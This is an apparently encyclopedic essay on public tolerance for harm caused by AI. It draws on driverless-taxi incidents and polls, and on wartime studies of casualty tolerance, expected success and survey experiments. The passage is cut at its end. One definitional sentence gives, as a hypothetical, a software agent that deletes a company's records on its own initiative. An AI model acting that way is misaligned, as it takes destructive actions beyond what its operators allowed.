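# Public tolerance for harm caused by AI, and whether perceived success sustains it

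## The question, the terms and four possible answers

Public tolerance for harm caused by AI is the public's willingness to let AI systems keep operating after they have hurt people. Political scientists, psychologists and researchers of technological risk have studied parts of the subject, including how many deaths people accept in a war, how much error they forgive in a machine, and whom they blame when it fails. Much of the direct evidence comes from driverless taxis, because their accidents happen in public and can injure people who never chose to ride in one.

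On 24 October 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the permits that let Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, run cars with nobody at the wheel. Three weeks earlier, a collision had seriously injured a pedestrian, as KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco* reported. The share of San Francisco voters who supported allowing driverless cars still rose from 44% in September 2023, the month before the collision, to 67% in July 2025, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), a poll published by a local advocacy group that favours the cars.

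Research on war suggests one explanation. *Success Matters* (Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver, 2006), a study of the Iraq war, argued that Americans' tolerance for military deaths depends on whether they think a war is right and whether they expect it to succeed, and that expected success matters more. Support did not always fall as deaths mounted. If AI follows the same pattern, the public will tolerate accidents as long as it expects the technology to succeed and approves of its purpose. The pattern may not hold for AI, because a robotaxi company putting pedestrians at risk in the course of business differs from a country sending soldiers to fight.

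### Harm, success and justification

AI-caused harm is injury, death or loss to which an AI system's own action or decision contributed, whoever is legally responsible. A robotaxi that brakes too late causes such harm, and so does a software agent that deletes a company's records on its own initiative. A chatbot that helps a swindler polish a letter does not, because the swindler made the decision. The definition includes accidents with several causes, which are common. *Please let the robots have this one*, an article in the American online magazine The Argument, cites a review of serious crashes involving Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The reviewers counted 30 to 40 such crashes in each six-month period and held the Waymo car at fault in only one or two.

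In research on war, casualty tolerance can mean the number of deaths a person says they would accept for a given military aim, or how much of their support remains after actual deaths. For AI, the equivalents are the accident rate people say they would accept and whether their support in polls holds after a crash.

Expected success is the belief that an undertaking will eventually reach its aim, which is different from a judgment of how it is going now. This difference is central to the wartime thesis. In the version in Reifler and Gelpi's *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War*, the American public can accept that a war is "not yet won" and that more lives will be lost. Similarly, someone might think today's driverless cars are clumsy and still expect them to drive better than people within a few years.

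Perceived success is what the public believes about results so far, and it may differ from measured results. The Argument put a Waymo's chance of a serious crash about 80% below a human driver's, but in its September 2025 national poll, only 28% of respondents wanted their town to allow self-driving cars and 41% wanted a ban. Those who wanted a ban mostly cited safety and trust. Few of them probably had much direct experience to base this on, since most Americans had never shared a street with a self-driving car.

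Justification is the reason offered for accepting the harm, together with whether people think it right. In war it is easy to distinguish from success, since a person can think a war both winnable and wrong. With driverless cars the distinction is harder to make, because companies mainly justify the cars by saying they will kill fewer people than human drivers do, which is also what success would mean. Among supporters in the GrowSF poll, "safer than human driving" was the most common reason for support, at 30%. The distinction is clear again when an objection has nothing to do with crashes and so cannot be answered with safety figures. Julia Mejia, a Boston city councillor, complained to Waymo's representatives that their cars would let people "choose to not support humans".

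### Social licence

Social licence is the public's continuing, informal acceptance of an activity. The term compares a community to a regulator that can grant or refuse permission to operate, though the community issues no document.

Most accounts trace the term "social licence" to mining. Thomson (2019), in *The social license to operate*, traced the industry's use of it to a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 1997. Jim Cooney, then an executive at the mining company Placer Dome, told the meeting that a mine needs both a legal licence from the government and an unwritten one from local communities, who could expose the project to conflict and delay by withholding it. Two months later the phrase came up at another World Bank meeting, in Quito, where both companies and communities welcomed it.

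Cooney did not coin the phrase, however. In *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'*, Vanclay (2026) found it in an American doctoral thesis on education, a Shell executive's speech of June 1996 and an August 1996 newspaper report about Australian banks, each time used as though the audience already knew it. A Royal Society of Arts inquiry into the future of British companies, which ran from 1993 to 1995, had used "licence to operate" in the same sense. The inquiry's director recalled hearing of the idea in 1992 from a former BP executive, who said it was current in the extractive industries. Oil and mining may therefore be the source after all, but some years earlier than is usually thought.

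Evidence that such a licence can constrain a company comes from the pulp industry. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and interviewed mill managers, regulators and activists. They defined social licence as the degree to which local communities, the wider society and groups within it accept a corporation and its activities. They distinguished it from a legal licence, meaning what the law requires, and an economic licence, meaning what customers and investors demand. The mills released on average 37% of the water pollutants their permits allowed, and some managers said they feared a bad name more than a fine. The researchers could not measure how much social pressure each mill faced, so the case for its influence rests on what people told them. The journal version,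 *Social license and environmental protection* (2004), concluded that fear of penalties and a sense of duty to the law could not by themselves explain why firms did more than the law required.

Formal permission is a permit or authorisation that a regulator can grant, restrict or withdraw, with a holder, a scope and a date. When the DMV suspended Cruise, it left in place the company's permit to test cars with a safety driver and told the company how to reapply for the others. A social licence is not defined this clearly. Vanclay describes it as something that communities grant over time and that a company cannot claim for itself. Open protest shows that a company lacks a social licence, but a company may lack one even when nobody protests.

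Trust also differs from social licence, though writers often treat them as the same. Trusting a company means being willing to risk loss through what it does. People can accept an activity without trusting the company, because they need the jobs or think the law is adequate, and they can trust a company's engineers while opposing its business. Trust is a large part of the definition of social licence that Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, both consultants to the mining industry, published in 2011. *A Measure of the Social License to Operate* (Boutilier, 2017) turned that definition into 12 statements with which local people agree or disagree. Vanclay thinks nobody should measure social licence at all. This disagreement matters for AI because most of the evidence there comes from polls, and a poll records opinion in one week, whereas a social licence has to last.

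### Four things that people call tolerance

Stated opinion is what people tell a pollster. Giving it requires no sacrifice, and what people say depends on the question. Two-thirds of San Francisco voters had supported allowing driverless cars, but a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll that asked what they thought of the cars found less enthusiasm. According to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, 42% called the cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings.

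Willingness to use concerns a person's own risk. As Waymo prepared to open in Denver in August 2026, Axios' *Poll* (2026) reported that 58% of voters there who had not ridden in an autonomous taxi thought they were unlikely to, while 32% thought they would. Some of the 58% may not want to stop others from riding. Some keen riders may never have considered nearby cyclists, who bear part of the risk without choosing to.

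A few officials decide on formal permission by applying a legal test. California's test is whether there is an unreasonable risk to public safety. The grounds given in the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) concern the cars and the company's conduct, not public opinion.

Political action covers votes, lawsuits, rallies and pressure on councils. It takes effort, so it comes mostly from people with strong feelings or a direct stake, such as taxi drivers. *Conceptualising social licence to operate*, a review of the academic literature, treats action as the link between what people think of a project and what happens to it. A company can survive much dislike if nobody acts on it, and can run into trouble even with a permit. Cooney warned in CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada* that energy companies without local support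 can get mired in legal challenges.

In San Francisco these four answers have differed more than once. Automotive Fleet's *DMV Suspends Cruise Deployment in San Francisco* (2023) reports that robotaxis gained full access to the city in August 2023, but the next month 51% of voters in the GrowSF poll opposed having them there. In October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. GrowSF's *Autonomous vehicles* records that by late 2025 opinion had shifted in favor of the cars, while a member of the city's governing board was holding a rally against them, backed by the Teamsters, a union that represents drivers. A researcher who looked only at permits would have found tolerance in August 2023 and none for Cruise in October. The polls and the rally give two further answers, and all three are correct about some aspect of tolerance.

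People may also rely on different beliefs when deciding how much harm to tolerate and how to vote. In *Iraq the Vote*, a study of the 2004 American presidential election, Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler found that expected success was the key predictor of how many deaths people would tolerate, while whether they thought the war had been right mattered more to how they voted. What people say they would accept is therefore weak evidence of how they will vote.

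### Four possible answers

Why does permission survive some accidents and not others? The wartime research suggests that it depends on success. On this view, an accident does lasting damage only if it lowers people's expectation that the technology will eventually work, and a run of good results can repair the damage. Executives in the industry talk as though they believe this. In October 2025, Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, was asked whether society would accept a death that a robot may have caused if robots had lowered the overall death rate. "I think that society will," Mawakana replied, as The Independent reported. At Davos in January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI would quickly lose the "social permission" to consume scarce energy if it did not improve outcomes such as health, according to Windows Central.

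Tolerance may instead depend on whether people think the risk is justified, given its purpose, who gains by it and who bears it. They would then accept an error rate in one use that they would reject in another. Public reactions to AI do vary in this way. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) contrasts software that assists radiologists, which may be welcome, with software that decides on treatment by itself, which provokes strong opposition. In the study, 587 Americans judged 100 uses of AI, and perceived risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability accounted for most of the variation in acceptability. The respondents judged uses in general, not in response to an accident, so the results describe initial tolerance but not how an accident would change it.

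Another possible answer is that public tolerance depends on how honestly and accountably the operator behaves after the harm. A company that reports a crash fully, pays the victim and changes its software might keep its permission to operate, while a company that hides the facts about a similar crash might lose it. The suspension of Cruise seems to fit this answer, but it cannot show whether dishonesty was decisive, because the California DMV cited misrepresentation of safety information and also found that the cars were unsafe. Settling that would require a comparison with a company that had a similar accident and was candid about it.

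Finally, some people may reject AI however well it performs. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports four studies of Americans' attitudes, in which between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI, depending on the use. Most of these opponents gave answers indicating that their opposition did not depend on the consequences. The researchers called some participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which AI would have helped them. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used it 42% less. The pattern is stronger for genetically engineered food. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin found that 93% of French opponents and 87% of German ones would prohibit it regardless of risks and benefits.

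Researchers dispute whether such people mean it. Gray and Schein's *No Absolutism Here* (2016), a reply to the same group's earlier work on genetically modified organisms, reanalysed the data and found that perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the supposed absolutists' moral judgments as disgust did. If that holds for AI, much of what sounds like refusal on principle is a firmly stated belief about danger, which a long enough safe record could weaken. There is some support for this in San Francisco, where strong opposition to driverless cars fell from 35% of voters to 16% between the two GrowSF polls. A good part of that opposition cannot have been fixed, though the remaining 16% may be.

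## What wartime polls show about casualties, success and justification

Most research on casualty tolerance starts from the work of the political scientist John Mueller. His *Trends in Popular Support for the Wars in Korea and Vietnam* (1971) compared polls that asked Americans whether their country had been right to send troops. Support started high in each war and then fell with the logarithm of American casualties, which means that a war lost as much support between its 100th and 1,000th casualty as between its 1,000th and 10,000th.

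For Vietnam the equation, which Janda, in *Multiple Regression & Log Transformations*, reprints for students, is:

support (%) = 121.7 − 15.8 × log₁₀(casualties)

Mueller's equation for Vietnam gives support of 74% at 1,000 casualties, 59% at 10,000 and 43% at 100,000. Early losses reduce support far more than later ones. An increase from 1,000 to 2,000 casualties lowers it by nearly 5 points, while an increase from 50,000 to 51,000 lowers it by little more than a tenth of a point. The Korean equation has almost the same slope, a drop of 14.9 points for each tenfold rise in casualties, although casualties mounted much faster in Korea. Mueller's casualty figures include the wounded, while most later researchers have counted only the dead.

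Mueller thought that Americans had become hardened to the wars' costs, but he also offered a simpler explanation for the slowing decline in support. People with misgivings abandon a war early, after fairly small losses, leaving committed supporters who are harder to convert. The decline could therefore slow even if no individual grew used to the deaths.

Mueller's equations account for 83% of the variation in support in Korea and 90% in Vietnam. But support fell during both wars, and Mueller acknowledged that anything that rose throughout, including the passage of time, would have fitted reasonably well. The better argument for casualties is that their logarithm fitted best and gave nearly the same equation for both wars, though they were fought at different speeds. Other causes are still possible. In Korea, the share who thought the war was not a mistake fell from 66% in August 1950 to 39%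 in December, and China entered the war between those polls. China's entry led to many American deaths and also ended any prospect of a quick victory, but in Mueller's equation, casualties account for the whole fall. Sidman and Norpoth (2012) later reexamined both wars using longer series of polls and some rare surveys that had asked about the chances of winning, and found that the prospect of victory did affect support.

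Mueller's polls also suggest that stating a reason for a war raises support only when people accept the reason. During the Korean War, one polling organisation's question mentioned that the troops had gone "to stop the Communist invasion", and it found about 15 points more support than a plainer question. In December 1950, for example, 55% backed the war on that wording and 39% on the other. The gap was about as large as the fall in support that came with a tenfold rise in casualties. When the polling company Gallup mentioned "Communist expansion" in a question about Vietnam in February 1967, support did not rise. Mueller warned that this comparison was imperfect, because Gallup had also given respondents an argument against the war.

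Mueller later extended the comparison to Iraq. In a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Mueller on Iraq*, he saw support fall steeply at first and more slowly later in all three wars, whether the casualties were draftees, volunteers or reservists.

### Costs, benefits and political leaders

Gelpi, Reifler and Feaver (2007), in *Iraq the Vote*, describe how Mueller's finding that casualties wear down support slowly turned into a belief that the American public will not tolerate casualties at all. The strategist Edward Luttwak called the prospect of high casualties the main political constraint on decisions about which forces to send into a crisis. Polls did not support this belief. James Burk found that support for the missions in Lebanon in 1983 and Somalia in 1993, which were supposed to be the clearest examples, did not collapse when soldiers died there.

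Eric Larson's *Casualties and Consensus* (1996), a study for the research organisation RAND, gave a different explanation of why deaths matter more in some wars than in others. He argued that people weigh an operation's costs against its benefits and rely heavily on political leaders in doing so. On his account, casualties do little damage to public support when Congress broadly supports the mission. Mueller's slope would then depend on what people think a war is for and whether their leaders agree.

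Louis Klarevas, a scholar of international relations, reduced the public's reasoning to two questions: "For what cause? And at what cost?" On his account, Americans would accept no more than a few dozen deaths for nation-building in Somalia but accepted hundreds of thousands in the Second World War. In the Second World War the stakes were higher, leaders were more united and victory came to look likely, so comparing the two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered. Polls taken during a single war hold more of these factors constant, which is why later arguments have relied so heavily on the Iraq studies.

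### Presidential approval during the Iraq war

In *Success Matters*, Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler tested their thesis on two kinds of data, starting with weekly ratings of President George W. Bush from 2003 to the election of November 2004. They divided the war into the invasion, the occupation, and the period after the United States handed sovereignty to an Iraqi government in June 2004. They then let the effect of deaths differ between these phases:

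approval = constant + b(phase) × log(deaths so far) + other influences, such as the economy

The value of b differed between phases of the war, so deaths did not have a fixed effect on opinion. Approval rose during the invasion despite the deaths, and fell steadily during the occupation as the toll grew. After the handover it stayed around 50%, although soldiers kept dying at the same rate. The researchers argued that this was because during the invasion the public expected to win, then lost confidence once the insurgency began, and regained some of it after the handover.

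Klarevas objected that a president's approval depends on much besides a war, such as hurricanes and petrol prices. Reifler and Gelpi showed in reply that, across the polls, Bush's general approval correlated at 0.95 with approval of his handling of Iraq and at 0.90 with the belief that the war had been worth it. Using either of those measures instead of general approval gave very similar results.

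A more serious weakness is that the weekly data contain no measure of expected success, so the phases serve as a proxy for it. Mueller's account also predicts the flat line after the handover, once the reluctant supporters have gone. The flat line could equally reflect an election campaign in which Republicans united. The rise during the invasion is harder to explain on Mueller's account, because the equation allows only decline.

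Later data give the researchers' account somewhat better support. When Reifler and Gelpi extended the series to the summer of 2005, deaths still had no effect on approval until shortly after the Iraqi elections of January 2005. Deaths began to erode approval again that spring, during a period when even Bush acknowledged setbacks. If the effect of deaths could only weaken, it should not have grown again. But the researchers decided after the fact which months had gone well, which gave them some freedom to make the periods fit.

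### How many deaths people said they would accept

The other data came from repeated national surveys between October 2003 and November 2004, which asked individuals directly about casualty tolerance. The last survey, just before the election, told respondents that about 1,000 American soldiers had died. It then asked whether, if no more soldiers died, they would support continued military action until a new Iraqi government could take over. Those who said yes got the question again with a total of 1,500 deaths, then 5,000, then 50,000, until they said no.

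Gelpi and colleagues report that 23% of respondents would not continue the war even with no further deaths, and another 24% would continue only if there were no more. About 53% would accept a total of at least 1,500 deaths, 33% at least 5,000, and 16% as many as 50,000. About 1,000 people had already died, so the 53% would accept at least roughly 500 more deaths.

The researchers also measured two beliefs that they expected to explain these answers. They asked respondents how strongly they approved or disapproved of Bush's decision to use force and, whatever they thought of that decision, how likely the United States was to succeed. Each question had four possible answers, scored from 0 to 3. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how each belief changed the odds that a person would accept a higher number of deaths, controlling for party, age, education, sex and ethnic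 minority status.

The model included an interaction, so the effect of each belief could depend on the other. One step up in expected success added 0.66 plus 0.25 times the rightness score to the log-odds of accepting more deaths. That step roughly doubled the odds for people who strongly disapproved of the invasion and quadrupled them for people who strongly approved. One step up in rightness added 0.12 plus 0.25 times the success score. It had no reliable effect on the odds of accepting more deaths among people who thought success was not at all likely, but multiplied them by about 2.4 among those who thought it very likely.

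Gelpi and colleagues also simplified each belief to a yes or no, which gives four groups:

| View of the war | Share of respondents | Chance of voting for Bush | Chance of accepting 1,500 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and likely to succeed | 49% | 83% | 89% |
| Right, but unlikely to succeed | 8% | 53% | 34% |
| Wrong, but likely to succeed | 15% | 26% | 40% |
| Wrong, and unlikely to succeed | 29% | 13% | 21% |

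The voting figures support the finding that rightness matters more than expected success in how people vote. People who thought the war was right but would fail were twice as likely to vote for Bush as people who thought it was wrong but would succeed. These two groups differed by only six points in casualty tolerance, 40% against 34%, and together made up less than a quarter of respondents, so the comparison is weak evidence that success matters more than rightness for tolerating casualties. The evidence is stronger on the full four-step scales, and stronger still among respondents who called foreign policy their most important issue, for whom the effect of expected success was more than two and a half times that of rightness. The table gives firmer evidence that the two beliefs interact. Most people who held only one of them were unwilling to accept 1,500 deaths, while nearly nine in ten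 of those who held both were willing.

Siroky's *Casualty Sensitivity in Wartime* reversed the ranking. In a poll of 1,014 adults from 27 March 2003, a week into the invasion, believing the war was right predicted support far better than believing it was succeeding. A later version of the paper carries a withdrawal notice, so its estimates deserve little weight. The pollsters also used different questions from those in the other surveys. They asked whether the campaign was successful at the time and whether the war was worth its cost, and they did not mention a number of deaths. Someone who thinks a war is right is already likely to say it is worth the cost.

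According to *Success Matters*, the public judged success in Iraq mainly by whether it had a stable democratic government and whether Iraqi forces could keep the country secure. But the survey question did not define "succeed", and the definition affects the answers. Mystery Pollster (2005), a blog about polling, cites a survey in which confidence in success in Iraq ranged from 37% to 64% depending on how the question defined it.

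The thesis was also never meant to apply to everyone. In their 2004 book *Choosing Your Battles*, Feaver and Gelpi had divided Americans into four groups. Solid hawks, about 30 to 35% of the public, support almost any mission regardless of casualties, and solid doves, 10 to 30%, oppose almost any mission. The casualty-phobic, 15 to 20%, support only missions with very few casualties. The remaining 15 to 40% are defeat-phobic. They accept mounting deaths as long as they expect to win, but turn against a mission that looks doomed. Expected success mainly affects support in this last group, whose size varies with the mission.

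### Klarevas's objections

The most detailed attack on *Success Matters* came from Klarevas, in a letter to the journal *International Security* that Reifler and Gelpi answered in the same issue. Part of the letter concerned a 1999 newspaper article in which Feaver and Gelpi had reported that Americans would on average accept about 30,000 deaths in an invasion to stop Saddam Hussein from developing weapons of mass destruction. Klarevas pointed out that the median answer was 500 and the most common answer 100. The median is the better figure for judging when a majority will turn against a war, because a few enormous answers can pull the average far above anything the majority would accept. Reifler and Gelpi complained that Klarevas had taken the figure out of context and referred readers to their book, but they did not dispute the median.

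Klarevas also used it to predict, in November 2003, that the 500th death would turn Americans against the war. The United States passed that number in late January 2004, and by April most Americans disapproved of Bush's handling of Iraq. The timing fits his prediction, but there was also heavy fighting in the city of Fallujah that April, which reduced confidence in success as well as adding to the death toll.

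Klarevas looked for the same threshold in the surveys of casualty tolerance. In October 2003, 32% of respondents would accept 500 deaths but not 5,000. By February 2004, after the 500th death, only 19% were in what looked like the same group. Reifler and Gelpi correctly replied that it was a different group, because the survey had raised its lower figure from 500 to 1,000 as the real toll grew. The share who would accept 5,000 deaths stayed at about 25 to 30% through most of the surveys.

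They pointed instead to the 1,000th death, which came in the autumn of 2004 amid heavy press coverage and an election campaign. In the original article, the share who would accept 1,500 deaths rose from 44% in June to 50% in October. The reply put the October figure at 53%, after Klarevas noticed that the published October figures added up to 104%. The comparison is also flawed because the survey asked about total deaths, which already stood at around 800 in June and more than 1,100 in October. Accepting 1,500 therefore meant accepting about 700 further deaths in June but fewer than 400 in October, which is easier to agree to. This cannot explain the whole rise, since the share willing to accept 5,000 also rose, from 23% in March to 33% in October. At the least, the 1,000th death did not cause the collapse that a fixed threshold would predict.

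Klarevas's broadest objection came from polls in 2006. That June, 54% of Americans in a CBS News poll expected Iraq to become a stable democracy, 55% in a Pew survey expected the United States to succeed in establishing one, and 54% in an NBC News and *Wall Street Journal* poll expected the American involvement to succeed eventually. Yet disapproval of Bush's handling of the war had been around 60% for months. Klarevas asked how majorities could expect success and still oppose the war if expected success sustained support.

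Reifler and Gelpi answered that their thesis is about change. Expected success had fallen by about 10 points since October 2004, and disapproval had risen by about the same amount. But American deaths had multiplied by about two and a half over that period, and Mueller's slope would predict a loss of about 6 points from that alone. With only two dates to compare, the data fit either account.

Their stronger answer was that disapproving of how a president runs a war is different from wanting to end it. In one of the June 2006 polls, 47% wanted the troops home as soon as possible and 50% wanted them to stay until Iraq was stable. In this narrower version of the thesis, people who expect success may still be unhappy with a war, but they are less likely to demand an immediate end to it. This version matters most for AI, because people can also be willing to let a company continue after they stop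 approving of how it behaves.

### Whether support comes first

All these analyses assume that people judge a war's prospects and then decide how many deaths they will accept. The political scientist Adam Berinsky argued that people may instead tell pollsters a war will succeed because they already support it. He and Gelpi debated the point in the comments on Mystery Pollster in 2005, and Berinsky returned to it with James Druckman in a 2007 review of the research in *Public Opinion Quarterly*.

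Berinsky's simplest argument is that people surveyed on the same day are judging the same war, so when they disagree about its chances of success, the difference must come from them, most likely from their politics. In support, he told readers of Mystery Pollster that research shows people's economic forecasts mostly follow their political views. Many Americans also knew few basic facts about the wars they were asked to judge, which makes it less likely that they estimated the chances of victory independently. David Moore of Gallup similarly thought that when pollsters leave success undefined, people answer with their general feeling about the war.

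If that is so, the model is partly using support to predict support. Expected success and casualty tolerance would both measure it, and they would correlate strongly even if one had little effect on the other.

Gelpi took the objection seriously and had several replies. One was that his team had estimated a model in which each belief could affect the other, and the estimates indicated that the effect ran from success to casualty tolerance. Such a model is reliable only if it uses a factor that influences one belief and has no direct influence on the other. Berinsky had seen an early version and doubted the team's choice of factors, one of which he recalled as support for the military in general. His doubt is understandable, since people who admire the armed forces may well accept more deaths for that reason alone.

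Gelpi also reported separate analyses for Republicans, Democrats, people who approved of Bush and people who did not. Expected success was the strongest predictor of casualty tolerance in every group, and the model fitted best among those who disapproved of Bush. This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that both answers merely express loyalty to the president. But some of Bush's opponents disliked the war less than others, and they may have been more hopeful about it for that reason. Gelpi and colleagues conceded in 2007 that causal direction is unknown in research of this kind.

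The two sides also disagreed about what to measure. When Berinsky used ordinary support for the war as the outcome, the results differed "in spirit" from Gelpi's. Gelpi answered that "support" mixes two opinions, whether starting the war was right and whether it should continue, and that only the second matters for keeping troops in the field. The distinction is sensible, but questions about hypothetical death tolls are also flawed. Few people have a figure in mind before a pollster offers one, and the same person might give different answers to a different series of numbers.

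The political scientist Paul Brewer reported on the blog that, in his work with Erik Voeten on opinion over time, events and casualties explained a good deal of the change in how successful the war seemed, but not much of the change in support for it. If perceived success drove support, the two should have moved together. The finding weakens the thesis but does not test it directly, because the data covered perceptions of the war's success and support for the war, not eventual success and tolerance for further deaths.

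Berinsky, like Larson, attributes public support for war mainly to political leaders. In an analysis of the Second World War and Iraq, summarised in Good Authority's *Public opinion dynamics during wartime*, he disputed that victories and defeats on the battlefield determine support. He argued that citizens follow leaders they trust, so they divide when those leaders divide, whatever is happening at the front. Larson thought that people use leaders' cues to weigh costs and benefits, while Berinsky doubted that they do much weighing. Polls can't easily distinguish these views, because both predict that casualties will reduce support more when leaders disagree. Gelpi and Berinsky agreed that the remedy was to change people's expectations in an experiment and see whether their tolerance for casualties changed.

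### Perceived success and results

Even if expecting success does sustain tolerance, those expectations may not match what is happening in the war. In *Failing to Win* (2006), Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney argue that people sometimes judge who won a conflict by comparing what each side gained with what it wanted, but that their judgement often depends on earlier expectations, a few vivid events and political pressure. One of their main cases is the Tet Offensive of 1968, in which communist forces attacked across South Vietnam. The attack was a tactical failure, but, as Gelpi and colleagues summarise the argument, the American press reported it as a disaster for the United States and as evidence of stalemate.

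However, Tet may have had a smaller effect on support than this suggests. In Mueller's data, particular events had fairly little effect on the decline in support for both wars. The share of people who think it was right to fight a war can fall slowly and steadily even when their view of how the war is going changes suddenly.

Leaders can affect perceived success, but probably less as a war goes on. *Reality Asserts Itself* (Baum and Groeling, 2010) argued that official rhetoric and the situation on the ground both shape opinion, and that their influence changes over time. Early in a war the public knows little and has few ways to check what it hears, so leaders have more room to describe events as they like.

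The Bush administration tried to use the research for this purpose. Feaver joined the staff of the National Security Council in 2005 and helped to draft a public strategy for Iraq. The journalist Scott Shane found Feaver's name in the properties of the document file, as the blog Mystery Pollster recounts, around the time that Bush gave a speech whose constant theme was victory. The blog's author doubted that the approach would work while casualties continued at the same rate. Gelpi denied that the findings meant Bush could rally the public simply by saying "victory". Over the following winter and spring, disapproval of the president's handling of the war stayed near 60%. Nobody can know what it would have been without the speech, but any gain was too small to restore majority approval.

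Actual good news had a larger effect, but only briefly. The capture of Saddam Hussein in December 2003 raised Bush's ratings on Iraq by 10 to 15 points, and the Iraqi election of January 2005 raised them by 7 to 10, according to Klarevas's count in the exchange with Reifler and Gelpi. Both gains lasted about six weeks. Klarevas classed these events as operational successes, distinct from the eventual victory that the thesis is about, so the brevity of the gains does not refute it. But a leader can hardly count on a run of such events. The death of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the head of al-Qaida in Iraq, raised the ratings by another 7 to 10 points in June 2006, and early polls suggested that the gain had disappeared within two weeks. By then news coverage had shifted to the number of American dead, which had passed 2,500.

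## What survey experiments on war show

Gelpi and Berinsky disagreed about whether people accept deaths because they expect a war to succeed, or predict success because they already support the war. Survey experiments can separate the two explanations. Researchers give respondents a short description of a war, called a vignette, and randomly assign some to read that victory is likely and others to read that it is doubtful. Both groups then contain about the same proportions of hawks and doves, and of the president's admirers and critics. If the first group accepts more deaths, earlier support for the war cannot explain the difference, because it did not affect which version anyone read.

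Even with random assignment, a sentence about the odds of victory may change several beliefs at once, since people who read that success is likely may also assume that the war will be short and the cause good. Respondents also accept the odds stated in a vignette, while in a real war officials, journalists and opposing politicians argue about them. An experiment can therefore show the effects of expecting success, but not whether people would come to expect it. Finally, respondents lose nothing by accepting 5,000 deaths in a fictional war.

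### The odds of success

Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler, in *Paying the Human Costs of War* (2009), reported experiments alongside their polls. In one, they asked about an operation without stating its aim, and assigned both the expected number of deaths and the chance of success. In another, they asked whether people would approve of replacing the government of Yemen, varied the reason, and let respondents estimate the chance of success themselves. Only the first design answers Berinsky's objection, because in the second, respondents' enthusiasm for the mission could still raise their estimates. The researchers concluded, as they had from the Iraq polls, that expected success mattered most.

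In *Norms, Diplomatic Alternatives, and the Social Psychology of War Support*, Hoffman, Agnew and colleagues (2013) repeated three of the team's experiments with 637 students at Purdue University. They suspected that people asked only about war assume diplomacy has already failed, since most Americans regard force as a last resort. Some students therefore got the original wording, while others also read that diplomacy was likely, or unlikely, to work.

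In the first experiment, students named the highest number of American deaths they would accept to stabilise a democratic government in Congo, or to strike Iranian nuclear facilities. Students who read that diplomacy would probably fail answered much like those who read nothing about it. Those who read that it might work had only about a third the odds of naming a higher range of deaths. In the Yemen experiment, the prospect of successful negotiations raised the probability of disapproving by 12%. Students who expected success still approved more, as in the original, but success was not the strongest predictor, and the number of deaths they expected made no detectable difference. The third experiment varied the information given about deaths, success and diplomacy, and the effects of the three cues depended on one another.

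The replication supports the finding that expected success increases tolerance for casualties, but it also suggests that the original questions overstated that tolerance by leaving out diplomacy. Hoffman and colleagues dropped students who misread the cue about diplomacy, which may have made the randomly assigned groups less comparable. But polls before the Iraq war fit their argument. In November 2002, 60% of Americans thought a military victory was likely, and in January 2003, 63% still preferred a diplomatic solution.

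*A Matter of Principle* (Dill, Myers and Schubiger, 2026) is the best recent test of how the odds of success affect support for a military intervention. It asked 3,360 Americans to imagine intervening in Esor, a fictional country whose government was threatening an ethnic minority, the Braam. Each respondent compared five pairs of plans. Four features of the plans varied at random: the chance of success (50% to 95%), civilian deaths among the Braam (up to 2,000), civilian deaths among the ethnic majority (up to 2,000), and the share of the Braam who wanted the intervention. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature changes the chance that people choose a plan, averaged over the other features.

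Raising the chance of success from 50% to 95% made respondents 19 percentage points more likely to choose a plan. Raising deaths from none to 2,000 made them 24 points less likely to choose it when the dead were Braam, and 22 points less likely when they belonged to the majority. The plans stated deaths separately, so respondents could not simply have taken better odds to mean fewer casualties. This is good evidence that expected success causes support. No plan had less than an even chance of success, so the experiment does not show how people would react to a mission that would probably fail. It also leaves out American deaths, the main concern of the wartime thesis.

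### Events and party leaders

If people follow their party's leaders, as Berinsky argues, a battlefield success should matter less than how those leaders interpret it. Guisinger and Saunders (2016) explain in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* that leaders are likely to have this influence on opinions about foreign policy because it is distant from most voters' everyday concerns, so voters depend on politicians to interpret it.

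Gelpi (2010), in *Performing on Cue?*, tested the two explanations in one experiment. Respondents read a newspaper story about the Iraq War that could contain news of events, the opinions of leaders, or both. Gelpi was particularly interested in information that contradicted what a reader already thought, such as good news about the war for a reader who opposed it. Surprising events changed attitudes significantly more than surprising opinions did, which he took as support for the view that people weigh costs and benefits.

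Paolino (2017), in *Surprising Events and Surprising Opinions*, reanalysed the experiment and objected that Gelpi had recorded only whether people supported the war, not how strongly. That measure would miss cases where a leader's cue strengthened existing support. Gelpi (2017), in *The Surprising Robustness of Surprising Events*, replied that if Paolino was right, a cue should have different effects at different points on the scale of support. Paolino had used an ordinal logit model, which in its standard form assumes that a cue shifts the odds equally at every point. Gelpi stood by the original result.

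Even if Gelpi was right about the statistics, the experiment tests only half of Berinsky's argument. The other half is public ignorance, which an experiment removes by telling everyone the news. It shows that people respond to events once they learn of them, but outside the experiment, a voter may hear of an event only from a politician who has already interpreted it. Epicenter's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?* describes work by Kertzer and Zeitzoff, who argue that people rely on their own core beliefs and take cues from a wider range of trusted sources than party leaders.

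### The purpose of a mission

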